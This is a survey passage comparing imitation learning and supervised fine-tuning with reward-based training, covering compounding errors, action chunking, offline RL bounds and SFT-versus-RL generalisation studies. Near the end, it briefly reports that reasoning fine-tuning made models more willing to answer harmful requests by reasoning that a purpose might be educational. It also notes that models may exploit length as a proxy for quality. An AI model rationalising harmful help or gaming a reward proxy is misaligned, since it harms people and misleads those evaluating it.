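In the 2022 experiments behind InstructGPT, an early model trained to follow instructions, the same team of about 40 contractors wrote demonstrations and ranked the models' answers. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* reports that labellers preferred the answers of the model trained with a learned reward 73% of the time over those of a 175-billion-parameter model fine-tuned only on demonstrations. The better-known figure of 85% comes from a comparison with GPT-3, which had no fine-tuning on demonstrations. The 73% figure is for a comparison with a model trained to imitate the labellers, not with the labellers' own writing.

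Ranking also produces a lot of information for the effort. Each InstructGPT labeller ranked four to nine answers at a time, and ranking nine answers gives 36 pairwise comparisons. If one in ten of a model's answers is excellent, a set of nine has a 61% chance of including at least one, and a labeller who could not have written it may still rank it first. Training on that judgement makes such answers more common. But judgement is limited too, as the labellers agreed with each other only about 73% of the time.

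### Copying stronger models, comparing weaker ones

SFT is no longer limited to copying human writers. Modern systems often use millions of demonstrations, some written by people and some by models, according to *From Tokens To Agents* (2026). For example, the 800 mathematical solutions in LIMO came from reasoning models. Using models as demonstrators can improve an SFT model a great deal without a learned reward, but a developer whose own model is already the best has no stronger one to copy.

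Preferences can help there, even when every available answer is poor. *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2025) argues that training on pairs of weak answers can produce a model better than either, as long as one answer is reliably better than the other. If one essay makes three errors and another makes six, SFT on the better essay teaches a strong model to make three errors. Training on the comparison instead teaches it that fewer errors are better, so it can learn to make fewer than three. The paper reports gains from such data in state-of-the-art training, and cites earlier work by Yao and colleagues in which models improved by training on pairs of wrong answers in which one was closer to the truth.

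This is much the same idea as T-REX, though preference tuning doesn't always use a separate reward model. It also has the same weakness. If the better essay is also longer, the model may learn to write longer essays instead of making fewer errors.

### Where average skill misleads

Demonstrator skill is a good guide to how well imitation will work when the network, the task and the number of demonstrations stay the same, as in the comparison of the robot operators. It is less reliable when any of these changes. In the can-moving task, BC with memory succeeded 92.0% of the time after copying the two inexperienced operators, while BC without memory succeeded 83.3% of the time after copying the two experienced ones. A developer who saw only the second result might pay for better demonstrations when a better network would help more.

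Low-scoring demonstrations don't always limit the clone to a low score either. In the news experiment, T5, a model trained only to imitate the reference summaries, scored 5.92 out of 7 for quality, while the references scored 5.54 at about the same length. The references' faults, like the driver's random wrong turns, may have been too irregular for T5 to learn. T5 also copied heavily from the articles, which makes invented facts less likely.

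A larger set of competent demonstrations can also produce a worse model. The InstructGPT researchers trained two other models on about a million examples each from public collections of language tasks. Labellers preferred these models' answers to the SFT model's only 27% and 30% of the time, although the SFT model had learned from about 13,000 prompts. The public collections contained mostly tasks that a program can grade easily, such as classification, while more than half of customers' requests involved open-ended writing or brainstorming.

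## Long tasks and mistakes that cannot be undone

According to the bound for BC with logarithmic loss, copying errors should not make a clone of the best demonstrator fall further behind as tasks get longer, provided the learner could in principle match the expert exactly. Foster and colleagues tested this prediction by varying the number of steps.

### Ten times as many steps

Two of their tasks were Walker2d, in which a simulated stick figure walks by moving its joints, and BeamRider, an Atari shooting game. The experts were networks trained by reinforcement learning on the true reward. The clones had the same network design, so they could represent the expert, but they started from new random weights. They learned from the expert's demonstrations without seeing any reward. As the horizon rose from 50 to 500 steps, regret stayed roughly flat in Walker2d and fell slightly in BeamRider. Foster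 and colleagues suspect longer recordings helped, since a 500-step demonstration contains ten times as many examples as a 50-step one.

The rewards were scaled so that the expert's total averaged 1 at every task length. Flat regret therefore means that the clone lost the same share of the expert's reward however long the task was, so its loss in raw points grew with the horizon. Longer versions of these tasks also add little new, because the 500th step of a walk is much like the 50th.

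The results in language were less clear. A small GPT-2 model learned to complete strings of three kinds of brackets, closing them in the right order, and a program checked its answers. With the number of demonstrations fixed, regret rose with length. It also rose slightly in a simple driving game. Foster and colleagues argue that longer versions of these tasks need a more complicated expert. As a rough measure of complexity, they multiplied the sizes of the expert network's weight matrices, and this product grew much faster for brackets than for driving. That fits their explanation, but two tasks and an indirect measure are weak evidence.

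### Where the guarantee breaks down

A learner that fits a separate policy for each step can still have regret that grows with H², and no offline method can avoid this in general. An expert who acts at random is a more realistic problem. Foster and colleagues constructed a task with three states, two actions and two candidate policies in which the number of demonstrations needed to keep the loss below a fixed number of points grows with H², even if the learner can question the expert during training. The growth is slower when no single action can change the expected return much. In a 100-step task with up to 1 point per step, the variance caused by the expert's random choices can be as high as 100², or 10,000. If no action can change the expected return by more than 3 points, the variance is at most 3² × 100, or 900. The main term in BC's data requirement is proportional to this variance,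 so BC would need about an eleventh as many demonstrations.

Length also matters when the learner cannot represent the expert, as when a small model copies a large one. Rohatgi, Block and colleagues (2025) analysed this case in *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier*. Suppose the best policy available to the learner is at a squared Hellinger distance of 0.001 from the expert. BC may instead pick a policy whose distance is around 0.001 × H. On a task of several hundred steps, that policy could be useless even though a good one was available.

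Rohatgi and colleagues proved that no training objective that sums step-by-step losses can remove this factor of H. This includes the objectives used in interactive methods such as DAgger. The demonstrations contain enough information to avoid the factor, but extracting that information can take an impractical amount of computation. Under a standard cryptographic assumption, no efficient algorithm can come close to removing the factor, even for a simple class of linear language models.

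### When actions are continuous

The proof for BC relies on the clone and the expert making the same attempt until their first disagreement. A language model can choose exactly the same token as its expert, but a robot that should turn a joint by 10.37 degrees will be slightly off on the first step. Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025) show in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* that a learner's average error can shrink towards zero while its chance of an exact match stays at zero. Rounding the angles makes exact matches possible, but the rounding errors can build up.

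The effect of small errors depends on whether they shrink or grow in later steps. Suppose every step adds an error of size e. If existing errors shrink by 10% per step, the total never exceeds 10e, however long the task is. Engineers call a system stable if disturbances fade in this way. If existing errors instead grow by 5% per step, the total reaches about 2,600e after 100 steps.

Surprisingly, Simchowitz and colleagues found that a clone can fail even when the system is stable both on its own and under the expert's control. Their proof uses two possible worlds that look identical in the demonstrations. Let z be a drift in a direction the expert never goes, and suppose the clone responds to it with an action of size az. With one choice of numbers, a clone that copies the demonstrated behaviour correctly will see the drift develop as

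$$z_{t+1}=(1.2+a)\,z_t\qquad\text{or}\qquad z_{t+1}=(-0.95+a)\,z_t,$$

depending on which world it is in. The drift fades only if the number in brackets lies between −1 and 1. In one world, a must be between −2.2 and −0.2, and in the other between −0.05 and 1.95. No value works in both. The best compromise, −0.125, still lets the drift grow by 7.5% per step, or about 1,400-fold over 100 steps. More demonstrations don't help, because the expert never drifts and so never shows the right correction. Doing nothing would be safe in both worlds, but it would not imitate the expert.

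The full theorem adds a part of the task that the learner can copy only approximately, and the copying error starts the drift. The resulting loss is at least proportional to that error times 1.05ᴴ, up to a ceiling. The factor 1.05ᴴ is about 130 after 100 steps and 17,000 after 200. The theorem covers smooth policies that react only to the current state and whose randomness, if any, is the same in every state.

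This limit applies to IRL too, unless the learner can practise. It even applies to offline reinforcement learning with the true reward. The learner can tell from a reward that drifting is bad, but not which correction would stop it. It could find that out with a few attempts in the environment. If the system is unstable without the expert's control, errors can double at every step, and in the worst case no policy learned only from the expert's ordinary demonstrations can prevent this. But Walker2d also has continuous actions, and cloned policies still worked over 500 steps there, so errors don't always grow exponentially.

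In *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning*, Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues (2025) proved that two changes can keep errors from growing exponentially. If the system is stable on its own, the clone can choose several actions at once and carry them out before reacting again, which gives errors time to fade. Many robot arms are stable because a separate controller steers them to whatever position the policy specifies. If the system is unstable, the expert can record some demonstrations while random noise disturbs the actions, so that the data include the expert's corrections. Unlike in DAgger, the expert doesn't need to see the learner's mistakes. In HalfCheetah, a simulated running task, enough noise improved BC about as much as more elaborate interactive methods did.

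### Why robots commit to several actions at once

Committing to a sequence of actions, called action chunking, was already standard in robotics. The policy takes one observation, predicts the next k actions, and carries out some or all of them before taking another. The robot cannot react in the meantime, which seems like a handicap.

Park and Levine (2026) studied the practice in *Behavioral Cloning Mystery*, using simulated demonstrators programmed to move like people, with smooth motions, varied strategies and occasional mistakes. Their simulator could produce up to 200,000 steps per second, so the policies could train on a constant supply of new demonstrations. On two manipulation tasks, policies that chose one action at a time still failed almost completely, so a shortage of data can't explain the failure. Policies that committed to 25 actions at a time, or half a second of movement,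 worked.

The usual explanation is that chunks leave fewer chances for errors to build up. With chunks of 25 steps, a 500-step task needs only 20 decisions. *Why Does Action Chunking Improve Behavioral Cloning Performance in Robotic Control?* (Lazzati, Stachowicz and colleagues, 2026) tests this explanation with a delayed policy, which makes a new decision at every step but bases it on what the robot saw several steps earlier. The table shows the percentage of successful attempts in simulation for policies trained on human demonstrations without a reward. Libero-90 is a set of 90 manipulation tasks, and the others come from the robomimic benchmark described above.

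| Task | One action at a time | Chunks | Fixed delay | Random delay |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Libero-90 | 68.9 | 89.2 | 94.0 | 93.6 |
| Can | 83.7 | 97.2 | 93.5 | 96.7 |
| Square | 69.0 | 85.4 | 80.8 | 82.4 |
| Transport | 3.3 | 12.6 | 7.9 | 12.1 |
| Tool Hang | 28.0 | 75.2 | 51.6 | 71.8 |

On Libero-90, the delayed policy beat chunking without reducing the number of decisions. Lazzati and colleagues suggest that old observations help because the robot has had less time to drift from what the expert saw. They also prove that chunks and delays have the same worst-case guarantee in smooth and predictable systems, so the improvement over using neither doesn't depend on making fewer decisions. Over 100 steps, a chunk or delay of ten reduces the possible growth in errors from about 10³⁰ to about 3 × 10¹⁰, though both figures are too large to be useful guarantees.

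A fixed delay did much worse than chunking on Tool Hang, so chunking must have another benefit. Lazzati and colleagues propose that a chunking policy works like a group of models. It learns to predict each action from the current view, from the view one step earlier, and so on, and using all these predictions makes individual errors less harmful. When they varied the delay at random to use more of the predictions, the success rate was within 4 points of chunking's or higher on every task. In Park and Levine's simulator, random delays worked well, but not as well as chunking.

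Another explanation, which Mandlekar and colleagues gave for the benefits of memory, is that people act on more than the current view shows. In one Libero task, the demonstrator pauses at a drawer handle before pulling. If the pause lasts ten steps and the view doesn't change, a policy without memory learns to pull with probability 1/11 at each step. It has a 25% chance of pulling within three steps, perhaps before the grip is secure, and a 15% chance of still waiting after 20. A policy that predicts several actions at once can include the whole pause in one chunk.

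Zeng, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) found strong support for this explanation in *Revisiting Open-Loop Execution in Robotics*. When they switched to demonstrators whose actions depended only on the current state in four simulated tasks, policies generally did best with a new observation after every action. On a furniture-assembly task, adding DAgger-style corrections to reduce compounding errors changed the best number of actions between observations much less than switching demonstrators did. Committing to several actions at a time no longer helped when policies had a long enough memory of past observations.

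Park and Levine's results fit this only in part. When their demonstrators made a new plan at every step, so that their actions no longer depended on the past, the gap between chunking and single actions narrowed but didn't close. Giving policies a memory of recent views made them better at predicting the demonstrations but worse at the task. Park and Levine suggest that such a policy may learn to repeat its last action, or that a longer input can differ from the training data in more ways. Zeng and colleagues used a network designed for long memories, which may explain some of the disagreement. Lazzati and colleagues also found little correlation across the Libero tasks between how much the demonstrator relied on the past and how much chunking helped.

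Hidden information and compounding errors therefore both seem to contribute. A badly timed pull can ruin a 50-step task as easily as a 500-step one, but longer tasks often contain more points where such a mistake is possible. A policy that gets through each point 95% of the time will get through ten in a row only about 60% of the time.

### Predicting where the expert is going

*When does predictive inverse dynamics outperform behavior cloning?* (2026), by Schäfer, Choudhury and colleagues, examines another way to improve imitation without a reward. A predictive inverse dynamics model first predicts a state the expert would soon reach, then chooses an action that leads there, whereas BC predicts the action directly.

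Splitting the problem helps when experts act differently in the same situation. Suppose half the players at a fork steer left, recorded as −1, and half steer right, recorded as +1. The best single prediction is 0, with an average squared error of 1. A model that knows where the player will be a moment later can predict the action exactly. In general, knowing the future state reduces the smallest achievable error by

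$$\Delta=\mathbb{E}_{s}\Big[\mathrm{Var}_{s'}\big(\mathbb{E}[a\mid s,s']\big)\Big],$$

where s is the current state, s′ is the future one and a is the expert's action. Δ measures how much the expected action depends on where the expert is heading. In use, the model has to predict s′, and errors in that prediction reduce the benefit. Roughly speaking, the two-part model needs no more data than BC as long as the extra squared bias from those errors is no larger than Δ.

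Schäfer and colleagues compared the methods on a route through the video game Bleeding Edge that had 11 milestones and took about 36 seconds, or roughly 1,080 frames. BC needed 66% more human demonstrations to reach 80% success. In four simpler navigation tasks, it needed three times as many on average and up to five times as many. These results show that BC's need for data on a long task can come partly from how it models the expert, which a developer can change without collecting preferences. The experiments didn't vary task length, so they don't show that BC's disadvantage grows on longer tasks.

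### When one judgement covers many steps

Long tasks cause a different problem for learned rewards. If a language-model agent makes 100 tool calls while trying to fix a program, and a person prefers another agent's attempt, that preference doesn't show which call was the mistake. Working this out is called credit assignment. A demonstration avoids the problem because it gives the expert's action at every step.

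When an agent sees only its total reward, longer tasks make it harder to learn which steps were right. As a simplified example, suppose an agent gets each of 100 steps right half the time and earns 1 point for each correct step. Getting one particular step right raises the total by 1, but luck on the other 99 typically moves it by about 5 in either direction. The effect of that one step takes about 400 attempts to reach two standard errors, or about 40,000 if the task has 10,000 steps. This is true even when the reward is perfectly accurate. Networks can share what they learn between similar steps, so real tasks are often easier than this.

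Errors in a learned reward can also add up. In Brown and colleagues' condition for beating a demonstrator, raising the discount factor γ from 0.99 to 0.999 means looking roughly 1,000 steps ahead instead of 100. A reward error of 0.01 then adds 20 points to the margin the learner needs, instead of 2.

One remedy is to judge shorter clips of behavior. T-REX used short clips, but it ranked each one by the quality of the whole game it came from, so a brilliant clip from a poor game could rank below a dull clip from a good game. Asking people to judge the clips directly would avoid those errors, but people might miss consequences that appear only after a clip ends.

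Another remedy is to estimate progress during the attempt, as the Physical Intelligence robots do with their value function. An expert could also score the available actions at each step. Foster and colleagues constructed a two-step task in which a learner matched the expert after a few episodes if it received such scores on its own attempts. The learner needed far more data if it had no scores, or had them only on the expert's recordings, because it then had to copy a complicated expert.

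Length can also favour a learned reward. The reward model's advantage in summarisation almost disappeared when summaries had only two words, which suggests that a simple judge can help more when answers are longer. That depends on whether the judge can assess the whole attempt. A reader can check a summary against a short post, but may not notice that an agent deleted a file 60 tool calls before it gave a convincing final answer.

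The number of steps alone is therefore a poor guide to which method will win. For imitation, the number of steps at which the policy can make a mistake it cannot correct matters more. If a cloned policy has a 0.1% chance of error at each of 1,000 steps and any error is fatal, it fails 63% of the time. If only five of those steps are irreversible and it can recover from errors on the rest, it fails 0.5% of the time. For a learned reward, the number of steps each judgement has to cover matters more than the total.

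## Situations the demonstrations do not cover

If a driver records trips only in summer, the recordings contain no braking on ice, so a clone trained on them has to guess in winter. The guarantees for BC described above don't cover this case, because they assume that the clone works under the same conditions as the expert. A reward could help by showing which unfamiliar actions work and by letting a learner practise again after conditions change. However, most of the evidence for both benefits comes from true or checkable rewards, which stay accurate in situations that no person has judged.

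### Measuring coverage

Kumar, Hong and colleagues (2022), in *When Should We Prefer Offline Reinforcement Learning over Behavioral Cloning?*, compared the two methods on fixed sets of recorded attempts. The reinforcement learner also received the true reward, which was zero at most steps and mainly showed whether an attempt had succeeded.

They measure how well the records cover a task with a coefficient C\*, the smallest number that satisfies

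$$d^*(s,a)\le C^*\,\mu(s,a)\quad\text{for every state } s \text{ and action } a.$$

Here d\*(s,a) is the share of steps in which the best possible policy takes action a in state s, and μ(s,a) is the share of records that show that action in that state. If the best policy brakes at one junction in 10% of its steps and only 2% of the records show braking there, C\* is at least 5. If the records come from the best policy itself, C\* is 1.

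For tasks where an attempt can earn at most 1 point in total, Kumar and colleagues derive a bound for each method on how far it falls short of the best policy. Up to constants and logarithms, the bounds are

$$\text{BC: }\;\frac{(C^*-1)H}{2}+\frac{|S|H}{N}\qquad\quad\text{offline RL: }\;\sqrt{\frac{C^*|S|H}{N}}+\frac{C^*|S|H}{N}$$

where |S| is the number of states and N the number of recorded steps. BC's first term is the price of copying a policy that differs from the best one, and no amount of data reduces it. Its second term comes from states missing from the records, where the clone in this analysis acts at random. Both terms for offline reinforcement learning shrink as N grows. The algorithm behind that bound is conservative: it subtracts a penalty from the estimated value of each action, and the penalty is larger for actions that appear in fewer records.

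Suppose a task has 100 states, a horizon of 100 and a million recorded steps. With perfect data (C\* = 1), the bound is 0.01 for BC and 0.11 for offline reinforcement learning. If C\* rises to 1.01, BC's bound rises to 0.51, while the bound for offline reinforcement learning stays at 0.11. At 1.02, BC's bound exceeds 1 and guarantees nothing. The bound for offline reinforcement learning is only 0.16 even when C\* is 2.

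For perfect data, the BC bound is consistent with Foster and colleagues' result, even though the bound contains H. N counts single steps, and each attempt supplies H of them, so the bound depends on the number of complete attempts. Kumar and colleagues also prove that when C\* is 1, no offline method can beat BC in the worst case by more than a logarithmic factor. A reward can therefore help only if the data is imperfect or the task has some helpful structure. The data can be imperfect even if the expert made no mistakes, because C\* also rises above 1 if the robot starts from different positions in use than it did in the recordings.

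### Doorways and cliffs

In Kumar and colleagues' analysis, it helps if a task has few critical states. A robot can get through a wide tunnel on many headings, but at a narrow doorway only a few actions avoid the wall. Kumar and colleagues call a state non-critical if it has a large set of actions that each lose at most ε/H compared with the best one. With ε = 0.1 and a horizon H of 100, such an action loses at most 0.001 points, so a robot that never does worse than this at any step loses at most 0.1 over the whole attempt.

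An expert in the tunnel may switch between several headings and sometimes pick a poor one. Behavioral cloning is trained to reproduce that mixture. A learner with a reward needs to find only one heading that works, which is easy when many do. At the doorway, both methods depend on having enough examples of the right action. On a walk along a cliff edge, one wrong step anywhere ends the attempt, so every state is critical and learning from a reward loses this advantage.

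Grasping resembles the doorway. A robot arm can approach an object along many paths, and it needs precision only when its fingers close.

Kumar and colleagues prove that offline reinforcement learning can do at least as well as BC when an attempt spends about one step, on average, in critical states. The proof also requires a minimum number of records of every action in every state, which is hard to satisfy because an expert's recordings rarely include actions the expert rejected. In small grid worlds, BC did best on perfect data. But when the test used different starting positions from the recordings, both offline reinforcement learning methods did much better than BC, even though the expert's choice in each state was still optimal.

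### Learning from a noisy expert

An expert who sometimes makes mistakes supplies some of those missing alternatives. Suppose at least a share b of the records covers each state and action that the best policy uses more than b/H of the time. The bound for conservative offline reinforcement learning then becomes

$$\sqrt{\frac{H}{bN}}+\frac{H}{bN}+\sqrt{b}+\frac{C^*|S|}{N}.$$

With a suitable b, the bound for learning from noisy data with a reward grows in proportion to √H, while BC's bound grows in proportion to H even on expert data. Kumar and colleagues conclude that noisy data with a reward can be more useful than the same amount of expert data without one, especially on long tasks. For the b they choose, though, the first bound exceeds 1, the highest return possible, so it indicates a trend but doesn't guarantee any level of performance.

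The experiments are more persuasive. In three simulated manipulation tasks, the expert was a scripted program, and a noisy version of it produced an equally large dataset that included failed attempts. The table shows success rates in percent for BC and for CQL, the conservative method from the robomimic tests above. Each task's name lists its stages.

| Task | BC, expert data | Untuned CQL, expert data | Tuned CQL, expert data | CQL, noisy-expert data |
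|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Pick, place, open, grasp | 14.5 | 12.3 | 23.5 | 85.7 |
| Close, open, grasp | 17.4 | 20.0 | 49.7 | 90.3 |
| Open, grasp | 33.2 | 22.8 | 51.9 | 92.4 |

Most of the improvement came from the noisy data rather than from adding a reward to expert data. The advantage over BC was 59 points on the shortest task, with a horizon of 40, and 71 points on a task with a horizon of 80. CQL with noisy data also beat BC with expert data on average across seven Atari games.

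On expert data, the reward alone gave CQL little advantage over BC. Across 11 expert datasets of maze navigation and robotic manipulation, untuned CQL beat BC on one, tied on one where both scored zero, and did worse on nine. Tuned CQL beat BC on eight, though some of the differences were small. On expert data from Atari games, untuned CQL was about level with BC, and tuned CQL beat it. Tuning used only recorded data to choose among saved policies and correct overfitting or underfitting. BC had a different advantage, because the researchers reported its best saved version. Results on human demonstrations were mixed even after tuning. CQL scored 78.1% against BC's 71.0% at hammering, 79.1% against 86.3% at opening a door, and 74.1% against 73.0% at handling a pen. BC had a clearer advantage on Mandlekar and colleagues' human recordings.

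Failed attempts can also contain useful pieces. *Should I use offline RL or imitation learning?* (Kumar, Kostrikov and Levine, 2022) describes a maze in which one recording goes from A through a crossing to a dead end, while another starts elsewhere and goes through the same crossing to the goal. No single recording leads from A to the goal. Offline reinforcement learning can join the two halves because it learns that the crossing is valuable, and then that moving from A towards it is valuable too. BC trained only on the best complete attempts can't do this. On a standard set of benchmarks, imitation-style methods performed about as well as offline reinforcement learning at walking and running but mostly failed in mazes. The exception was BC that received the goal as an input, which did well in mazes without estimating future reward.

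### When the reward comes from the same narrow data

These results don't automatically carry over to a learned reward. A true reward gives a dropped object zero points even if the expert never dropped one. A reward model fitted only to expert recordings has no example of a dropped object, so the score it gives one may be arbitrary. The conservative penalty doesn't solve this, because it guards against having too few records and shrinks as they accumulate, but a reward model can still score the same kind of state wrongly every time.

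Human judgements of the noisy attempts could fill the gap. In the manipulation tasks, the reward signalled success, and people could provide roughly the same information by marking each recording as a success or a failure, as Physical Intelligence's operators did. The case for noisy data should then carry over as long as people can recognise success reliably. The case is much weaker for a reward inferred from expert demonstrations alone, because that reward has to extrapolate in the same situations as the cloned policy.

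### New starting positions and goals

A reward may still extrapolate better than a policy. The right action depends on both what counts as success and how the world responds, and a policy mixes the two. Ice on the road, like the roadworks in the earlier example, changes the right actions but not the reward, so the same reward can be used to train a new policy. This argument fails if the learned reward describes the demonstrations instead of the task, for example by giving points for being on the streets where the expert drove.

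Szot, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *BC-IRL*, found that common IRL methods learn rewards that give little guidance away from the demonstrations. These methods train the reward to separate the expert's behaviour from the learner's, and the simplest way to do that is to score states highly when they lie close to a demonstration. In one test, four demonstrations led to a goal in the middle of a plane. AIRL, a widely used IRL method, learned a reward shaped like an X along the four paths, with uniformly low values elsewhere. A learner that started between the arms of the X had no reward signal to guide it towards the goal.

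BC-IRL judges a reward by the policy it produces:

1. The policy practises briefly and updates itself to score better on the current reward.
2. The algorithm compares the updated policy's actions with the expert's, using the ordinary BC loss.
3. It calculates how a small change in the reward would have changed the policy update, and adjusts the reward so that the next update brings the policy closer to the expert.

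The reward has to guide the policy from any state it reaches during practice, so it can't be flat away from the demonstrations. In the test on the plane, the reward was bowl-shaped, improving steadily towards the goal. New policies trained with it from unfamiliar starting points ended at an average distance of 0.04 from the goal, compared with 0.53 for AIRL. AIRL's result varied a lot between runs, and its policy reached 0.08 with three times as much practice, so part of the difference was that AIRL's reward required more practice.

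In a harder test, a simulated robot arm had 20 steps to bring its hand within 10 centimetres of a target. Szot and colleagues provided 100 demonstrations with targets inside a 20-centimetre cube, then drew new targets from larger cubes that contained the original. The table shows success rates in percent.

| Method | 25 cm cube | 40 cm cube | 55 cm cube |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| New policy trained on BC-IRL's reward | 100 | 100 | 76 |
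| New policy trained on AIRL's reward | 96 | 94 | 34 |
| BC-IRL's original policy | 94 | 70 | 48 |
| BC | 86 | 56 | 35 |

The original cube fills about half of the smallest test cube, an eighth of the middle one and a twentieth of the largest. BC succeeded much more often than it would have if it could reach only familiar targets, so it did generalise to some extent.

The comparison is uneven because the policies in the first two rows practised in the new setting and BC did not. BC-IRL's original policy, which had no such practice, beat BC by 13 points in the largest cube, and training a new policy on the reward added another 28. Being able to practise is an advantage of having a reward, since BC has nothing to practise with, but only if the robot can safely try things out after conditions change. AIRL had the same chance to practise, and its reward transferred well to the middle cube but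 did no better than BC in the largest. A learned reward can therefore extend the range of the demonstrations considerably or hardly at all, depending on how the algorithm fits it. Reaching for a point is also an easy case, because distance to the target describes the whole task.

### Does SFT memorise?

The best-known comparison in language and vision, *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes* (Chu, Zhai and colleagues, 2025), tested changes in rules and appearance. The researchers started with an 11-billion-parameter Llama model that reads text and images. They gave it some SFT, then continued with either more SFT or reinforcement learning with a checkable reward, using the same amount of compute for each.

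In one task, the model had to combine the values of four playing cards into an expression equal to 24. The jack, queen and king each counted as 10 in training, but as 11, 12 and 13 in the test. In the other task, the model had to follow directions through a city, which were given as compass directions in training and as "left" and "right" in the test. In both cases the prompt stated the new rule. Further tests changed the city or the colour of the cards. The table gives scores in percent.

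| Change at test time | Shared starting model | After more SFT | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| New card values, text | 11.5 | 3.4 | 15.0 |
| New card values, images | 11.2 | 5.6 | 14.2 |
| New direction words, text | 80.8 | 1.3 | 91.8 |
| New direction words, images | 35.7 | 2.5 | 45.0 |
| Red cards instead of black | 23.6 | 13.7 | 41.2 |
| Other cities instead of New York | 16.7 | 11.1 | 77.8 |

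For the new direction words, the scores count correct single steps. SFT made the model worse in every row, most of all when the direction words changed. Reinforcement learning always helped, but it added only about 3 points with the new card values. The gains also depended on letting the model revise its answers after the checking program flagged an error. Reinforcement learning raised the score on the text version of the card game by 0.5 points with one check per problem and by 6.0 points with ten.

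Chu and colleagues also found that reinforcement learning made no progress without SFT, because the model's answers were too disorganised for the program to grade. After too much SFT, the model was so closely fitted to the old rules that reinforcement learning could not restore its performance under new ones.

### Better demonstrations

*Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization* attributes the collapse to training prompts that never varied. The researchers trained models on the same card game and on Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes onto targets. After SFT with the commands "up", "down", "left" and "right", a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters solved 98% of familiar puzzles, but none when the prompt renamed the commands 1 to 4. When the researchers kept the new names in the prompt but graded the answers by the old ones, its score rose to 93%. The model could still solve the puzzles, but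 it had learned to ignore the part of the prompt that was always the same during training.

If that is the cause, varying the prompts should fix the problem. The researchers gave the four commands random names in each training example and, separately, tried demonstrations that included step-by-step reasoning. The table shows the Qwen model's success rates in percent.

| Training | Familiar puzzles | Commands renamed 1 to 4 | Larger grid, two boxes |
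|---|---:|---:|---:|
| SFT on answers | 98 | 0 | 19 |
| SFT on answers, varied prompts | 91 | 89 | 9 |
| SFT on reasoning | 100 | 80 | 28 |
| SFT on reasoning, varied prompts | 100 | 98 | 40 |
| Brief SFT, then reinforcement learning | 90 | 69 | 10 |

Varied prompts solved the problem of new names but didn't help with harder puzzles, which required demonstrations of reasoning. In the card game, too, supervised fine-tuning with both varied prompts and demonstrations of reasoning beat reinforcement learning on almost every test.

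This explains well why the original SFT models failed, but it is weaker evidence that imitation can replace reinforcement learning. The demonstrations of reasoning came from a model that had already learned each task by reinforcement learning, and the researchers kept only its correct answers. The reinforcement learning baseline was also weak in places, with a Llama model solving only 43% of familiar Sokoban puzzles.

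The number of demonstrations also matters. *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"* trained models on mathematics and tested them on 12 other kinds of reasoning. Reinforcement learning with a checkable reward raised a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model's average score on these tests from 33.8 to 43.8. SFT on about 15,000 correct solutions, one per problem, did worse. SFT on 39,000 correct solutions, as many as reinforcement learning had produced, came close to reinforcement learning's score. It matched reinforcement learning, as described earlier, when the researchers added 98,000 solutions with wrong final answers, perhaps because these still contained correct intermediate steps.

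The paper's explanation is that larger datasets cover more of the rare solution methods. The researchers had another model label the methods in each solution and found 138, most of them rare. Small datasets show mainly the common methods, and models trained on a larger dataset used the rare ones more often on new subjects. Reinforcement learning gets this variety without anyone planning for it, because it samples several solutions to each problem.

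*Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT* adds that many studies may have stopped training too early. A 14-billion-parameter Qwen model trained on 20,480 worked maths solutions at first got worse at several other subjects and wrote very long answers, but it then recovered and surpassed its starting scores. After eight passes over the data, its score had risen from 37.5% to 55.1% on a programming test and from 44.1% to 63.3% on graduate-level science questions. Training on demonstrations from a simple arithmetic game raised the science score to 53.0%, which suggests that habits such as checking and backtracking transfer between subjects. Training on lower-quality maths solutions lowered it from the original 44.1% to 38.4%. These figures compare SFT with the starting model, not with reinforcement learning, and smaller models gained little. The training also made models more willing to answer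 harmful requests, sometimes after reasoning that the purpose might be educational.

For models that read images, *Why Does RL Generalize Better Than SFT?* (2026) also treats the data as the main problem and proposes filtering the SFT examples to narrow the gap.

### Changing the loss

Other researchers keep the demonstrations and change how SFT learns from them. As Jiang and colleagues explain, the SFT update can take the form of a reinforcement learning update:

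$$\nabla\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}}=-\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\left[\frac{\mathbb{1}[y=y^*]}{\pi(y\mid x)}\,\nabla\log\pi(y\mid x)\right].$$

The fraction acts as a reward that is zero for every answer except the demonstrated one, y\*, where it equals one divided by the model's probability of giving that answer. A demonstrated answer the model would give half the time gets a reward of 2, and one it would give 1% of the time gets 100. SFT therefore pulls hardest towards the demonstrated answers the model was least likely to give, which may be unlikely because they contain an essential new fact or just an unusual phrase.

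Dynamic fine-tuning (DFT) multiplies the loss on each demonstration by the model's probability of producing it, so the model learns mostly from demonstrations to which it already assigns high probability. Zhu, Su and colleagues (2025), in *Anchored Supervised Fine-Tuning*, found that this helps in mathematics but can let the model drift far from its starting point on tasks that require knowledge. Their method adds a KL penalty to limit the drift. With 100,000 maths demonstrations, a Qwen model averaged 19.2% on five tests after ordinary SFT, 26.0% after DFT and 30.5% after DFT with the penalty. With 10,000 medical examples, a Llama model that started at 31.4% scored 33.4% after ordinary SFT, 29.2% after DFT and 42.0% after DFT with the penalty. Adding the penalty to ordinary SFT didn't help in medicine, so the improvement there came from combining it with DFT.

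Zhu and colleagues describe the results as comparable to reinforcement learning, but their main comparison includes only versions of SFT. That comparison shows that the standard loss fails to use some of the information in demonstrations, but it doesn't show how much of the gap with reinforcement learning a better loss would close.

### What training erases

Narrow demonstrations can also damage abilities the model already had (catastrophic forgetting). *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) analyses a simplified model that first chooses a strategy and then an answer. In this model, SFT leaves probability only on the demonstrated strategies. Reinforcement learning strengthens every strategy that works on the training problems, so more of the earlier behaviour survives. In the paper's experiments, the amount of forgetting depended on the source of the demonstrations. A large Qwen model's solutions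 caused much broader losses in a Gemma model than in a smaller Qwen model, whose behaviour was closer to the teacher's. After SFT, the smaller Qwen model beat the reinforcement learning models on graduate-level science questions.

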